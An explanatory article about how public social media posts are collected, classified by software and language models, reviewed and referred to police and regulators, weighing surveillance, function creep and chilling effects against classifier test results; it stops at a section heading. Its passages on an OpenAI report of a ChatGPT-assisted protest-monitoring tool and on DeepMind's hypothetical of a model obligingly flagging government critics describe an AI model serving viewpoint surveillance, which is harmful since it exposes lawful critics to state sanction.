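# Automated monitoring of public social media posts and their referral to authorities: surveillance, self-censorship and safeguards

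## How a public post reaches an authority

Social media monitoring is the collection and analysis of posts on platforms such as Facebook, X and Reddit by people other than the posts' intended readers. It began in marketing, where companies wanted to know what customers thought of their brands. Marketers call it social listening, a term that now covers any systematic collection and analysis of public posts to learn what people are saying about a subject. The police then adopted the same software. MPR News' *As police monitor social media, legal lines become blurred* (2014) found that many British forces used one such product to keep in touch with residents and to spot trouble. The author of a post has more at stake when it is selected and sent to an authority, meaning a public body with power over that person, such as the police, a regulator or an immigration agency.

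After an attacker killed three officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal force, in 2014, a review found that the public had posted useful information during the attack, but too much for the force to use. The RCMP responded by creating a monitoring programme called Project Wide Awake (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Investigation of the RCMP's collection of open-source information under Project Wide Awake*, 2024). Many governments had reached similar conclusions by 2019, when *Social Media Surveillance* (Shahbaz and Funk, 2019), a study for the US democracy group Freedom House, counted advanced monitoring programmes in at least 40 of 65 countries.

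Suppose Dan spends an afternoon at his local police station and that evening posts, "Three hours at Northgate police station and nobody would take my statement. Somebody should burn the place down." A friend would read this as exasperation. It is also a complaint about a public service, a criticism of the police and, on its face, an incitement to arson.

### Collection and filtering

Dan's post can leave the platform in several ways. Some platforms let outside software request posts in bulk through an interface, on the platform's terms. A program can also scrape posts without the platform's help, by loading pages as a browser would and copying the text. If a platform shows pages only to account holders, the scraper needs accounts. According to Truthout, Meta, the owner of Facebook, sued the monitoring company Voyager in 2023 for creating 55,000 fake accounts and taking information from around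 1.2 million profiles.

Police can also buy from a vendor that has already collected the posts. Zignal Labs, whose product the US immigration agency ICE has licensed, claims in its marketing that it analyses more than eight billion posts a day, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025). Prices can be modest. Truthout found that police in Washington DC paid $47,950 in 2018 for seven annual licences from the vendor Dataminr.

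Vendors also sell data other than social media posts. Several RCMP divisions had used a product called Babel X since 2016, and in late 2021 the force rolled it out centrally under Project Wide Awake to replace Social Studio, a marketing product. Babel X gives users paid databases of mobile phone locations and material from the dark web, along with forums that ordinary search engines do not index. The RCMP described all of it as "publicly available", but that phrase has a narrower meaning in Canadian privacy law. A company may collect personal information without consent only if it falls into a few listed categories, and the Privacy Commissioner has accepted a telephone directory with an opt-out as one of them but rejected social media profiles. The RCMP replied that the law on vendors did not matter because its officers went back to the original web page to capture anything they wanted. The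 Commissioner disagreed and could not conclude that the collection was lawful. He asked the force to stop drawing on sources behind a login until it had checked them, but the force declined.

Nobody can read eight billion posts, so the next step is to discard most of them. According to the Brennan Center (2020), a US law and policy institute, police programs typically filter by keyword, location or other data. Social Studio let officers save a search, rerun it automatically and join terms with AND and OR. A search for *Northgate* AND *police* AND (*burn* OR *bomb*) would catch Dan's post. So would a search for every post that mentions the station, or every post from a list of accounts that includes his. Filters can be very loose. In October and November 2020, the Los Angeles police tested a tool that gathered millions of tweets from across the United States, and internal documents released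 by the Brennan Center show that a large portion concerned protests for police reform.

### How software decides on a label

Posts that pass the filter go to a concern classifier, software that labels each post by whether it belongs to a chosen type of concern, such as a threat, self-harm or a complaint.

The oldest kind of filter is a list of words. If "burn" is on the list, the filter labels Dan's post and also "I burn with shame at how I spoke to the officers", but it misses "somebody should torch the place". *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study from Spotify of how platforms moderate content, compares such filters to a "find and replace" tool and notes that small alterations easily defeat them.

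To build a trained classifier, annotators first read thousands of posts and mark each one as a threat or not, following written guidelines. A training program then adjusts a model's numerical weights until its outputs match those marks as closely as possible. The finished model gives any new post a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a model is never given the guidelines and learns whatever distinguishes one group of labeled examples from the other. Dan's score therefore depends on how the annotators marked angry exaggeration, and they may well have disagreed about it.

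A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works from the written guidelines directly. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) puts the method in a line of notation. The operator joins three texts into one prompt,

*q* = instruction + policy + content,

and the model returns *P*(*y* = 1 | *q*), the probability of the label "violation" given that prompt. The sample prompt in that paper also has slots for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. With a prompt like that, Dan's label can depend on what he wrote last week as well as on the remark about the station.

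The software flags a post if its score is above a threshold that someone has set. Suppose Dan's post scores 0.62 as a threat. The software flags it if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also produces more false positives, which are posts flagged as threats that are not threats. Because real threats are rare, false positives can easily outnumber them.

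OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading language model, which is also slow and expensive to run on every post. For some subjects, the company first runs small, fast classifiers tuned to miss little, then uses the larger model only on what they flag. The main advantage of a language model is that the category it looks for can be changed, so an agency with one fixed category and plenty of labelled examples might sensibly stay with the older classifiers.

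### One instruction, many targets

The same model, reading the same stream of posts, can give different results depending on the operator's instruction. If the instruction is "Flag posts that threaten violence against police staff or buildings", Dan's post is a borderline case. If it is "Flag posts that complain of delays at a police station", his post clearly matches, and he may get an apology. If it is "Flag posts that express hostility to the police", his post also clearly matches, but he ends up on a list of critics. This last version is viewpoint-based monitoring, which selects posts by the opinion they express.

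Changing what a trained classifier detects requires new guidelines, new annotation and retraining. OpenAI's model, which anyone may download and modify, needs only a new policy text. The company's examples of targets range from cheating in video games to fake product reviews. *Menta* (2025) applies the same flexibility to welfare by prompting a small language model to act as a psychologist and judge a social media post for signs of mental health conditions.

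A tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a model that identifies people in despair can, with different instructions, identify people who plan to join a march.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a ban on a group of accounts, probably Chinese in origin, whose operators had used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a "social media listening" tool. According to that material, the tool looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and sent the results to Chinese authorities. The code was mostly set up to run llama3.1:8b, a small model that Meta releases for free. OpenAI could not verify the sales claims or tell whether anyone had deployed the code, so the case is only weak evidence that such tools are in use, though it is good evidence that people want to build them. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese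 accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* covers a similar plan for a "probe" that would search for content its operators defined as extremist, ethnic, religious or political.

Rewording a policy can also change the results unintentionally. Palla and colleagues took 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled and had the language model GPT-4o-mini classify them under differently worded versions of the same policy. Two versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, were almost equally accurate (78.90% and 78.97%) but produced different labels for some of the requests. Playlist requests differ greatly from threats against the police, and newer models may be more consistent. Still, *Case as Judge* (2026) describes the same weakness and proposes a system that compares each new item with a library of decided cases and labels it by a vote among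 the sufficiently similar ones. Operators change the policy by relabelling the old cases.

All this makes auditing hard. To find out why the software flagged Dan in March, an auditor needs the exact instruction it was using then. Palla and colleagues recommend a "prompt genealogy" that records each change and the reason for it, though they admit that documenting every small edit would be a burden.

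### From a flag to a file

Flagged posts join a queue, usually with the highest scores first. The software may add other signals. Shahbaz and Funk list link analysis, which maps connections between people; sentiment analysis, which assigns an attitude to a post; and guesses at where the author has been or will be.

In human review, a person checks a flagged post before anyone forwards it or acts on it. The reviewer can consider facts that the score doesn't reflect, such as Dan's three hours on a bench.

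Figures for the whole chain are rare, but FIFA (2026), football's world governing body, published some for the group stage of the 2026 World Cup, where it scanned for abuse of players and officials:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts and comments scanned | over 6 million |
| Sent to human review | 225,000 |
| Confirmed as abusive | over 89,000 |
| Accounts escalated for further investigation | about 1,000 |
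| Cases that met the legal threshold for a case file | over 100 |

Reviewers confirmed that about 40% of the posts sent to them were abusive. Without this review, some 136,000 more posts would have been passed on as abuse. By the day before the final, FIFA had reported more than 1,000 serious threats to the police and other authorities (FIFA, 2026).

If the reviewer lets Dan's post through, someone has to work out who he is. If he doesn't use his real name, an analyst can look for the same nickname on other sites. *Social Media Monitoring*, by the US digital rights group EFF, notes that analysts can also run photographs through face recognition. Privacy settings offer limited protection. WIST, a tool that one RCMP unit used for a time, could reconstruct a Facebook user's hidden friends list by checking whose public lists included that user. The RCMP said that nothing from WIST went into its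 reports.

The flagged post is then forwarded, usually with details of its author, to a public body that can act on it, and that body may pass it on to others. The Boston police run an intelligence centre that shares information with other agencies, and the Brennan Center (2026) obtained its reports on threats around the November 2024 election. In them, the centre first stated that it knew of no specific, credible threat, then circulated items such as an attempted drone attack on an energy facility, reported from Tennessee.

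Storage gets the least attention but may matter most to Dan. His post, the score and his name can remain in a vendor's archive and in several agencies' files after he deletes the original. The Boston centre keeps no central audit trail, so it would struggle to trace where his details had gone.

### Who does the watching

The Boston centre does its own monitoring, using a vendor's software and accounts under false names. It chooses the search terms and also sees the posts of everyone who turns out to be of no interest.

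An authority can instead pay a contractor to monitor posts. ICE proposed this in its requirements for a threat-monitoring service, which included daily reports and a count of negative references to the agency. Under this arrangement, the contractor's staff make the early judgements about who looks dangerous and pass their conclusions to the authority.

In other cases a regulator, a charity or a private body such as FIFA monitors posts and refers what it finds. Germany's media regulators do this with a tool named KIVI, and staff check what it flags before a case goes to the lawyers, according to the Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia's *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech*. The police never see the posts that the referring body discards.

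Platforms can also detect and report posts themselves, and in the European Union they sometimes must report them. The Romanian regulator ANCOM summarises Article 18 of the Digital Services Act as requiring a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The law leaves room for doubt about whether Dan's remark would count, and the European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* shows that officials were still asking in January 2026 which national offences the article covers.

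### Counting complaints or finding complainers

A lot of social listening is aggregate, which means it produces a number or a trend, while individual listening identifies a particular person, such as Dan. A water company may want to know how many people in each district complained about dry taps this week. Health bodies track posts about diseases in the same way. The WHO's *Mpox taxonomy for social listening* gives analysts search terms and topic categories and tells them to compare the results over time.

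US federal agencies do both kinds of monitoring. The Brennan Center's *Federal Government Social Media Surveillance, Explained* separates "situational awareness", in which offices such as the disaster agency follow lists of keywords and websites during breaking events, from threat detection, which looks for potential violence. But even a count of complaints starts as a table of posts, each linked to an account. Unless someone removes the account details early, a water company counting complaints also holds a list of complainers, even if it doesn't want one. Ethicists at the University of Zurich and WHO colleagues therefore raise privacy as an issue even for social listening in public health.

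Function creep is the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes other than those its owners set it up for. An example would be the city later using the water company's table to find out who was organising a protest over water bills.

Purpose limitation is the rule that a body that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Under that rule, the company could keep counting dry taps but could not hand over the protesters' names.

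A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or activity because they fear the consequences. If officers visit Dan about his post, his neighbours may stop writing about the station, including about faults it ought to fix.

How much this should worry people depends on three factual questions: whether monitoring widens, whether it silences people, and whether safeguards hold. Shahbaz and Funk describe US agencies turning tools once justified by terrorism on travellers, students and protesters, which shows that monitoring can widen but not how often it does. Dan's neighbours might go quiet, or they might never hear about the visit, and it takes careful study to distinguish fear of the police from boredom with a platform. On safeguards, Boston's police began drafting a comprehensive policy on their use of social media in February 2022 and had not finished it by May 2026.

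## Arguments about why monitoring widens and why people fall silent

A water company that counts complaints about dry taps has already done most of the work it would need to find people who complain about the government. This is why critics worry about function creep. Spelled out, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To monitor posts for any purpose, a public body needs a supply of posts, somewhere to keep them, software to sort them and a channel to someone who can act on the results.
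2. These things take money and effort to set up, but none of them belongs to one purpose.
3. A body that has them can look for something new just by changing its search terms or instructions.
4. So each new target costs far less than the original one.
5. Officials tend to do more of a thing when it gets cheaper, and some official usually has a use for another target.
6. So the system will acquire new targets unless law or politics prevents it.

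Adding a target to monitoring software costs little, but paying people to review the extra posts costs more. FIFA's World Cup scan sent 225,000 posts to human reviewers, and an extra category of abuse would have given them more to read. Staff costs rise with each new target unless an agency skips human review, so the argument that monitoring widens because adding targets is cheap applies most strongly to the agencies with the weakest checks.

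The claim about officials need not imply bad faith, because Volokh (2003) shows in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that widening does not require it. The American law professor begins with guns. Someone might reasonably oppose a gun register they would otherwise accept, because it might make others more likely to vote for confiscation later. The government would know from the register who owns guns, so seizing them would be cheaper.

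Another post on The Volokh Conspiracy applies the idea to street cameras. Voters choose between no cameras, moderate surveillance and maximum surveillance, and they rank the options like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | maximum | moderate | none |
| 26% | none | moderate | maximum |
| 18% | none | maximum | moderate |
| 14% | moderate | none | maximum |

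In a straight vote, the town would choose no cameras over maximum surveillance by 58 to 42, but moderate surveillance over no cameras by 56 to 44. Once the cameras are up, it would choose maximum over moderate surveillance by 60 to 40, because the 18% who never wanted to pay for cameras would now rather get full use out of them. The town ends up with the option it would have rejected at the start, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

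The percentages are invented, and the result depends on that 18%. If they had ranked moderate surveillance second, the final step would have failed by 58 to 42. Still, a police manager could plausibly oppose buying a monitoring licence but, once it is bought, think it silly to leave it unused. With social media, the later step may never come to a vote, since an officer can save a new search. Volokh, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, advises asking of any proposal what information and tools it would give the government, and which later actions these would make cheaper.

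Monitoring can also change what people will put up with, whereas in Volokh's example everyone's preferences stay fixed. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) points out that privacy law often relies on social norms to decide what counts as a violation. When the law ignores small intrusions, people get used to them, and the next intrusion then looks normal too.

Either way, a system may become something else without anyone noticing. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data system properly does. The water company might go from counting complaints by district to counting them by street, and then to listing the twenty people who complain most. Each step looks small, but a list of names is a different kind of thing from a count. A writer for the AI Now Institute, a US research group, objects that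 definitions like this make creep sound exceptional, when algorithmic systems normally take on new functions. That seems right about what the systems can do. Whether agencies use that capacity is a separate question, and the press does not report on systems that have kept to their purpose for ten years.

Records could refute this argument. If it is right, agencies that own monitoring tools and face no binding limit should take on new targets sooner than similar agencies that lack the tools or face such a limit. If most agencies with the tools and no such limit kept to their original targets for years, the claim that officials do more of what is easy would look wrong, at least for monitoring.

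### What researchers saw coming

In 2021, the use of language models to pick out critics was still a forecast. That year, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. Under surveillance and censorship, they imagined a user asking a model to flag any text that criticises the government, and the model complying. They argued that sifting the data from mass surveillance had once taken millions of human analysts, but a language model could be turned into an accurate classifier with only a few training samples. This would make finding dissenters cheap, and people who expected surveillance might censor themselves.

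They marked the risk as "anticipated", meaning that no one had yet established how likely it was. They were, if anything, too cautious about cost, since an operator no longer needs even those samples. The "social listening" tool that OpenAI described in 2025 closely resembles their imagined example, though perhaps nobody ever used the tool.

People who built language technology at the time were aware of such problems but did not dwell on them. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, ran an online survey of researchers and practitioners between April and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. Of 256 participants, only 48 gave complete responses, nearly all of them from Europe and North America. Among those 48:

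- 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always.
- 37.5% felt positive about the support their institution gave them on preventing misuse.
- The most common answer about prevention, at 31.8%, was that they took no steps. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that were less open to misuse.

With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by ten points or more. People who finish a questionnaire about dual use probably also care about it more than their colleagues do, so the field may have been less attentive than the respondents were.

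The respondents also rated how open their own tasks were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. Text mining and information extraction, arguably the closest fields to the monitoring of posts, had the lowest averages, at 2.7 and 2.8, even though respondents named surveillance as a harm for both. These averages may rest on as few as three answers each, so they are very weak evidence.

Read literally, the definition of dual use in *Thorny Roses* might not cover a government that used a classifier to punish its critics under its own laws. The definition covers the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent, and it counts "violence" as harm but not "sanction", which includes penalties that those in power regard as justified.

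### Whether a public post is fair game

The obvious defence of monitoring is that Dan made his remark about burning down the police station in a public post, when he could have told a friend or locked his account. A passer-by may read the post, a journalist may quote it and his landlord may think less of him for it. It would be strange if the police, who have a duty to prevent arson, were the only people obliged to ignore it. If somebody then burned the station down, few people would accept Dan's privacy as a reason for having ignored the post.

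This defence also has a free-speech version. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, argues that people say less when they fear violence from another speaker, as well as when they fear government punishment. Citron and Penney (2019), in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, describe women and members of marginalised groups withdrawing from online life after harassment, and argue that law can help to change the norms that drive them away. If authorities ignore threats, some people may therefore stay as silent as they would if everyone were watched.

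Critics of monitoring object to collecting and storing many posts, and can grant that a single reading of a single post does no harm. Dan's posts over six years may together reveal his shifts, his illness, his union and his children's school, although no one post reveals all of them and no passer-by would read them all. A vendor's archive also keeps a post after people would have forgotten the same remark made in a pub.

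The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, "contextual integrity", holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Passing it on can therefore violate someone's privacy even if it was never secret. Dan's neighbours know about the three-hour wait and read his post as a grumble. An analyst on a threat desk reads the same words without that background, and for a purpose Dan never had in mind. A breach of norms does not by itself make a new practice unacceptable. Nissenbaum also asks whether the practice should be welcomed or resisted (Penney, 2022, *Understanding Chilling Effects*), and reading a credible threat might well deserve welcome.

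Both sides have to concede something. Defenders of monitoring have to concede that the state may not collect, keep and link all public posts merely because anyone may read them, since their examples only involve people reading. The duty to act on threats also doesn't justify listing people who criticise the police, and the argument from that duty depends on monitoring being able to distinguish threats from complaints, which needs to be tested.

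Critics' points about archives and profiles don't apply to an officer who reads one post because a neighbour reported it and who keeps no copy. Their appeal to context also fails if people come to expect the police to read everything they post, as *Privacy Nicks* suggests they might, because monitoring would then fit existing norms. Critics need another reason to resist it, and they usually argue that monitoring makes people fall silent.

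### Fear of a mistake

American judges and lawyers began to describe speech as "chilled" in the early 1950s, during the hunt for communists. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978), which gave the fullest early theory of this effect, treats silence as a sensible response to risk.

Even if Dan is quite sure that his post is lawful, he knows that the police and the courts make mistakes, that laws can be vague, and that defending himself would cost money even if he won. If he is rational, he weighs how likely and how serious these harms are against what the post is worth to him. A grumble about a police station isn't worth much, so even a small risk might lead him to delete it. Schauer's list of feared punishments includes fines, prison, civil liability and the loss of a government benefit. Losing a benefit would matter a great deal if a welfare office were reading the posts.

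Schauer accepts that the law should deter real threats, but he objects when it also deters people who have done nothing wrong. In his account, monitoring makes this worse because it raises the chance that an official will see a lawful post and misread it. If he is right, false positives waste reviewers' time and also give people a reason to keep quiet, since their own lawful posts might be flagged.

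Penney, a legal scholar, doubts that people think this way. He argues that most people don't know the law well enough to be unsure about it. He also cites research by Feldman and Harel, which found that when people know a rule is vague, they can interpret it in their own favour and carry on. He adds that fear of legal punishment can't explain why people hold back when no punishment is possible.

### Following other people

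Penney argues instead that people who are unsure what to do copy others. He draws on an experiment from the 1930s by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but seemed to drift in the dark. People gave varying answers when they were alone, but when they answered aloud in groups of three, they tended to settle on the same distance. They kept to the group's answer when they were later alone.

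On this account, Dan writes politely about the station without calculating anything, because he has a vague sense that someone may be watching and notices that his neighbours write politely about it. Kaminski and Witnov's *The Conforming Effect* makes a similar case and adds that people may conform without realising it. In more recent experiments, which Morales and Samahita (2025) describe in *Conformity and Silence*, people also shifted their stated views towards a perceived norm when they knew that their views might be published.

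The difference matters when measuring a chilling effect. If Dan replaces an angry post with a polite one, the number of posts stays the same, so a researcher who only counted posts would miss the change.

Penney predicts that surveillance chills speech more than a statute does, and that a threat aimed at a particular person chills it most. American courts have tended to assume the reverse. They often strike down vague statutes for their chilling effect, but the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chilling Effect* recounts that in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court dismissed a case brought by opponents of the Vietnam War who complained that army surveillance had chilled their speech.

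In Penney's earlier survey, the effects followed the order he predicts, and he plots them as a "chilling effects curve" that rises as the threat becomes more personal. The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because he fitted a quadratic to three levels of personalisation, and a quadratic can always pass through three points. The order doesn't favour conformity over fear as the explanation either, because a personal legal threat is also the one most likely to end in court.

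The theory is also easy to stretch too far. In the Salon essay *Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech Extend Far Beyond Campus*, Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that American students have stopped protesting because they are afraid. They may be right, but they mention apathy as another explanation, and they treat the large protests in Minneapolis as a counterexample without explaining why fear did not stop people there.

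People may also worry more about their followers than about the state, and this can silence them without any police involvement. In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20. Users who had larger audiences and felt less supported were less likely to express their opinions, and those who did speak often adjusted what they said to suit the group.

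### A model of dissent

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models the calculating version of Dan mathematically. The model has one authority and many individuals. Each individual has a desired level of dissent, *δ*, between 0 and 1, and a boldness, *β*, which is how much they value speaking as they wish compared with avoiding punishment. Each individual chooses how much dissent to express, *a*, from 0 to *δ*.

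The authority makes three choices. Its tolerance, *τ*, is the most dissent it will let pass. Its severity, *ψ*, is the size of the punishment. Its surveillance, *ν*, runs from 0 to 1 and affects the chance that it sees what someone has said:

chance of being seen = *ν* + (1 − *ν*)*a*

Even with no surveillance, then, the authority tends to notice loud dissent. An individual's payoff is

*β*(1 − *δ* + *a*) − punishment.

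In the simpler version of the model, the authority gives the same punishment to everyone it sees going beyond what it tolerates. Someone who wants to go beyond that limit then has only two sensible options: to say everything they want to, or to stop exactly at the limit.

Suppose that Dan has *δ* = 0.5 and *β* = 2, and that the authority has *τ* = 0.1 and *ψ* = 1.2. If Dan stops at the limit, he is safe and his payoff is 2 × (1 − 0.5 + 0.1) = 1.2. If he speaks his mind, his payoff is 2 minus the punishment he can expect:

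| Surveillance | Chance that the authority sees Dan's post | Expected punishment | Payoff from speaking | Payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.20 |

So Dan speaks when there is no surveillance and holds back when there is a lot of it, although the rules and the penalty are the same in both cases. More generally, people who want to exceed the limit do so only if their *δ* is above

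(*βτ* + *νψ*) / (*β* − (1 − *ν*)*ψ*),

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. For people as bold as Dan, this threshold rises from 0.25 without surveillance to about 0.61 with it. A neighbour who is equally bold but angrier, with *δ* = 0.7, keeps posting. Surveillance has removed the moderate critics and left the furious ones.

The pattern reverses if the punishment grows with the offence, and only mild criticism survives. With surveillance still at 0.6 and a punishment of 2.5 times the distance by which someone exceeds the limit, people as bold as Dan speak freely if their *δ* is 0.3 or less. Angrier people who are equally bold tone their posts down to 0.3.

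The model's main result is that, for any population, some policy silences everybody. Under this policy, the authority tolerates no criticism, sees everything and threatens a punishment so severe that even the boldest critic decides not to speak. Because everyone keeps quiet, it never has to punish anyone. Few prosecutions are therefore poor evidence that people feel free to speak, since there could be few under either a tolerant government or one that frightens people into silence.

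This policy works only if people believe the threat, and a real authority would not know everyone's boldness in advance. Daymude and colleagues therefore also simulated an authority that learns by trial and error. In each round it slightly changed one of its three settings at random and kept the change unless the combined cost of dissent and punishment rose. In one run with 100,000 individuals, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing most of the population added too much to that cost. It then gradually tightened all three settings, and by round 5,000 it had suppressed nearly all dissent. When individuals were bold enough on average, the authority usually failed to find such a policy within 10,000 rounds and tolerated almost everything instead. The researchers conclude that early dissent may deter an authority from becoming more extreme.

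Some of this follows from what the model leaves out. The authority loses something by punishing people but loses nothing by watching them, so the model assumes cheap monitoring in its most extreme form from the start. The authority also never punishes anyone who stays within the limit, which rules out Schauer's innocent speaker, whom an official misreads. If such mistakes were possible, even a mild post would carry some risk, and people might retreat further than the model predicts. Because the authority wants as little dissent as possible, the model fits a censor much better than a suicide-prevention service.

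The individuals in the main model also do not influence one another. In a side calculation, Daymude and colleagues let people move towards the average of their neighbours. If bold dissidents are rare, the cautious majority almost always pulls them towards silence, which is close to what Penney would expect.

### How evidence could tell these accounts apart

Daymude and colleagues say Penney's survey fits their model, in which people weigh up punishments, while Penney cites it as evidence of conformity. Results that both theories predict can't show which is right, so researchers need situations in which the theories predict different results.

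They agree that people cannot react to monitoring they have never heard of or suspected. Speech should therefore change when the monitoring becomes public, rather than when an agency quietly starts using the software. If criticism of the police had been falling for months before anyone knew about the software, the cause was probably something else, perhaps the audience effects that Wang and colleagues describe.

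A neighbourhood forum where nearly everyone complains about the police would be a better test. If people fall silent because they fear punishment, news of monitoring should reduce complaints there as it would elsewhere. If they follow the norms of their group, members should keep complaining, or even complain more. Penney could reply that obeying the law is a stronger norm than fitting in with the forum. But he would have to say so before seeing the results, because choosing the norm afterwards would let him fit his theory to either result.

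Schauer's and Penney's accounts also differ on how people would respond if the police made a binding and believable promise never to act on lawful posts. People should start speaking again fairly soon on Schauer's account, but on Penney's the promise might do little until they saw others speaking.

If every offence carries the same penalty, the model also predicts that more surveillance will silence moderate critics before equally bold critics who are furious. Researchers could test this by asking people privately for their views and comparing the answers with their posts. If the furious critics fell silent first, this version of the model would be wrong.

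## What classifier tests show about wrongly flagged posts

The police can appeal to their duty to act on threats only if their software can distinguish threats from complaints, and the more often it fails, the more Schauer's innocent speaker has to fear. Three figures describe a classifier's performance. Recall is the share of real threats that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are real threats, and it is the figure an officer reviewing those posts most needs.

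Precision depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all posts that are real threats. Suppose that people in Dan's country publish 10 million posts a day and that 100 of these are real threats. A classifier catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else, which sounds excellent. It flags 90 real threats, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 posts, or about 10,000. So

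precision = 90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Officers would read about 110 harmless posts for every real threat and would still miss ten threats a day. In the next table, one number changes at a time.

| Change to the example | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Classifier catches every threat | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless posts | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
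| 1,000 threats a day | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% |
| Half of all posts are threats | 4.5 million | 5,000 | 99.9% |

Perfect recall barely helps. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth helps about as much as having ten times as many threats, because

true flags / false flags = (threats / harmless posts) × (recall / false positive rate).

In practice the base rate tends to matter more because it varies so much, from one in two in many test sets to one in 100,000 in this example. An agency can raise it only by looking where threats are common, not by improving the software. FIFA's World Cup figures imply that its software wrongly flagged about 2.3% of harmless comments, 23 times the rate in the example. Yet about 40% of its flags were correct, because at least 1.5% of the comments it scanned were abusive.

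### Tests on threats

Threats are rare even where nobody removes them. In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (Chen, Beland and colleagues, 2025), three trained coders read the same 30,000 posts from Reddit's political forums, the right-wing network Parler and a forum for "incels", men who blame women for their lack of a partner. At least two of the three coders judged 243 posts (0.81%) violent. The share ranged from 0.12% on Reddit to 1.56% on Parler.

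The researchers then built a balanced test set, with as many harmless posts as violent ones. A simple word-counting model labelled 73.6% of them correctly. When they trained the model on YouTube comments instead, its accuracy on the same posts fell to 68.0%. Accuracy on the YouTube comments fell from 82.2% to 72.3% when they trained the model on the posts instead of the comments. Chen and colleagues find this encouraging, and it does suggest that threats look somewhat alike on different platforms. But guessing would score 50%. If the model errs equally often on violent and harmless posts, it flags about a quarter of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are violent, would then drop from 74% in the balanced set to about 2% in the full 30,000 posts and about 0.3% on Reddit.

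Language models do much better. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) mixed 915 threats from two existing collections with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 texts that earlier annotators had judged not hateful. The paper reports F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only if both are perfect.

| Harmless texts in the mix | BERT, a 2018 model | Llama-2, fine-tuned |
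|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77.5 | 92.8 |
| 5,000 | 59.4 | 81.4 |
| 10,000 | 25.5 | 89.6 |

The older model performs much worse as threats become scarcer, while Llama-2 maintains most of its performance. Even in the last row, however, 8% of the texts were threats, a higher share than on Reddit's political forums. Llama-2's scores in that row imply that about 93% of the texts it flagged were threats and that it wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the harmless texts. With the same error rates on Reddit's political forums, about 15% of the posts it flagged would be threats. This estimate is rough because the 0.6% rate is based on about six mistakes in about 1,000 harmless texts.

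### Random posts

A balanced test set therefore inflates precision through arithmetic alone. It can also do so by leaving out the posts that are hardest to judge. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three annotators label each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful. They ran publicly available classifiers on these tweets and on older test material, and measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. It was 87.2% on sentences written to test classifiers, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

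Some of that fall is due to how rare hateful tweets are, and more of it is due to tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which made up almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. People would have had to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch 80% of the hateful ones.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 4,000 Bluesky posts. The researchers labelled the posts themselves, following Bluesky's rules, and gave the models the same rules.

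| | Random posts | Posts Bluesky had already flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share that broke the rules | 2.7% | 83.7% |
| Precision of Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 88% |
| Precision of GPT-5.6 | 31% | 87% |

The models and the rules are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the posts. The random sample contained only 27 posts that broke the rules, so the figures in the first column are approximate. They imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 1.5% of harmless posts and GPT-5.6 about 3.6%. Bluesky's rules also cover pornography and graphic images. A system looking only for threats might make fewer mistakes, but it would need to make far fewer because threats are so rare. Bluesky's own system made no false flags in the random sample but found only 12% of the violations.

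The models also flagged roughly half as many posts when Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to instructions that had only listed the labels. None of the models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations, but organisations such as universities and news outlets seldom post violent jokes that a model could mistake for threats.

### Tests on suicide risk, extremism and complaints

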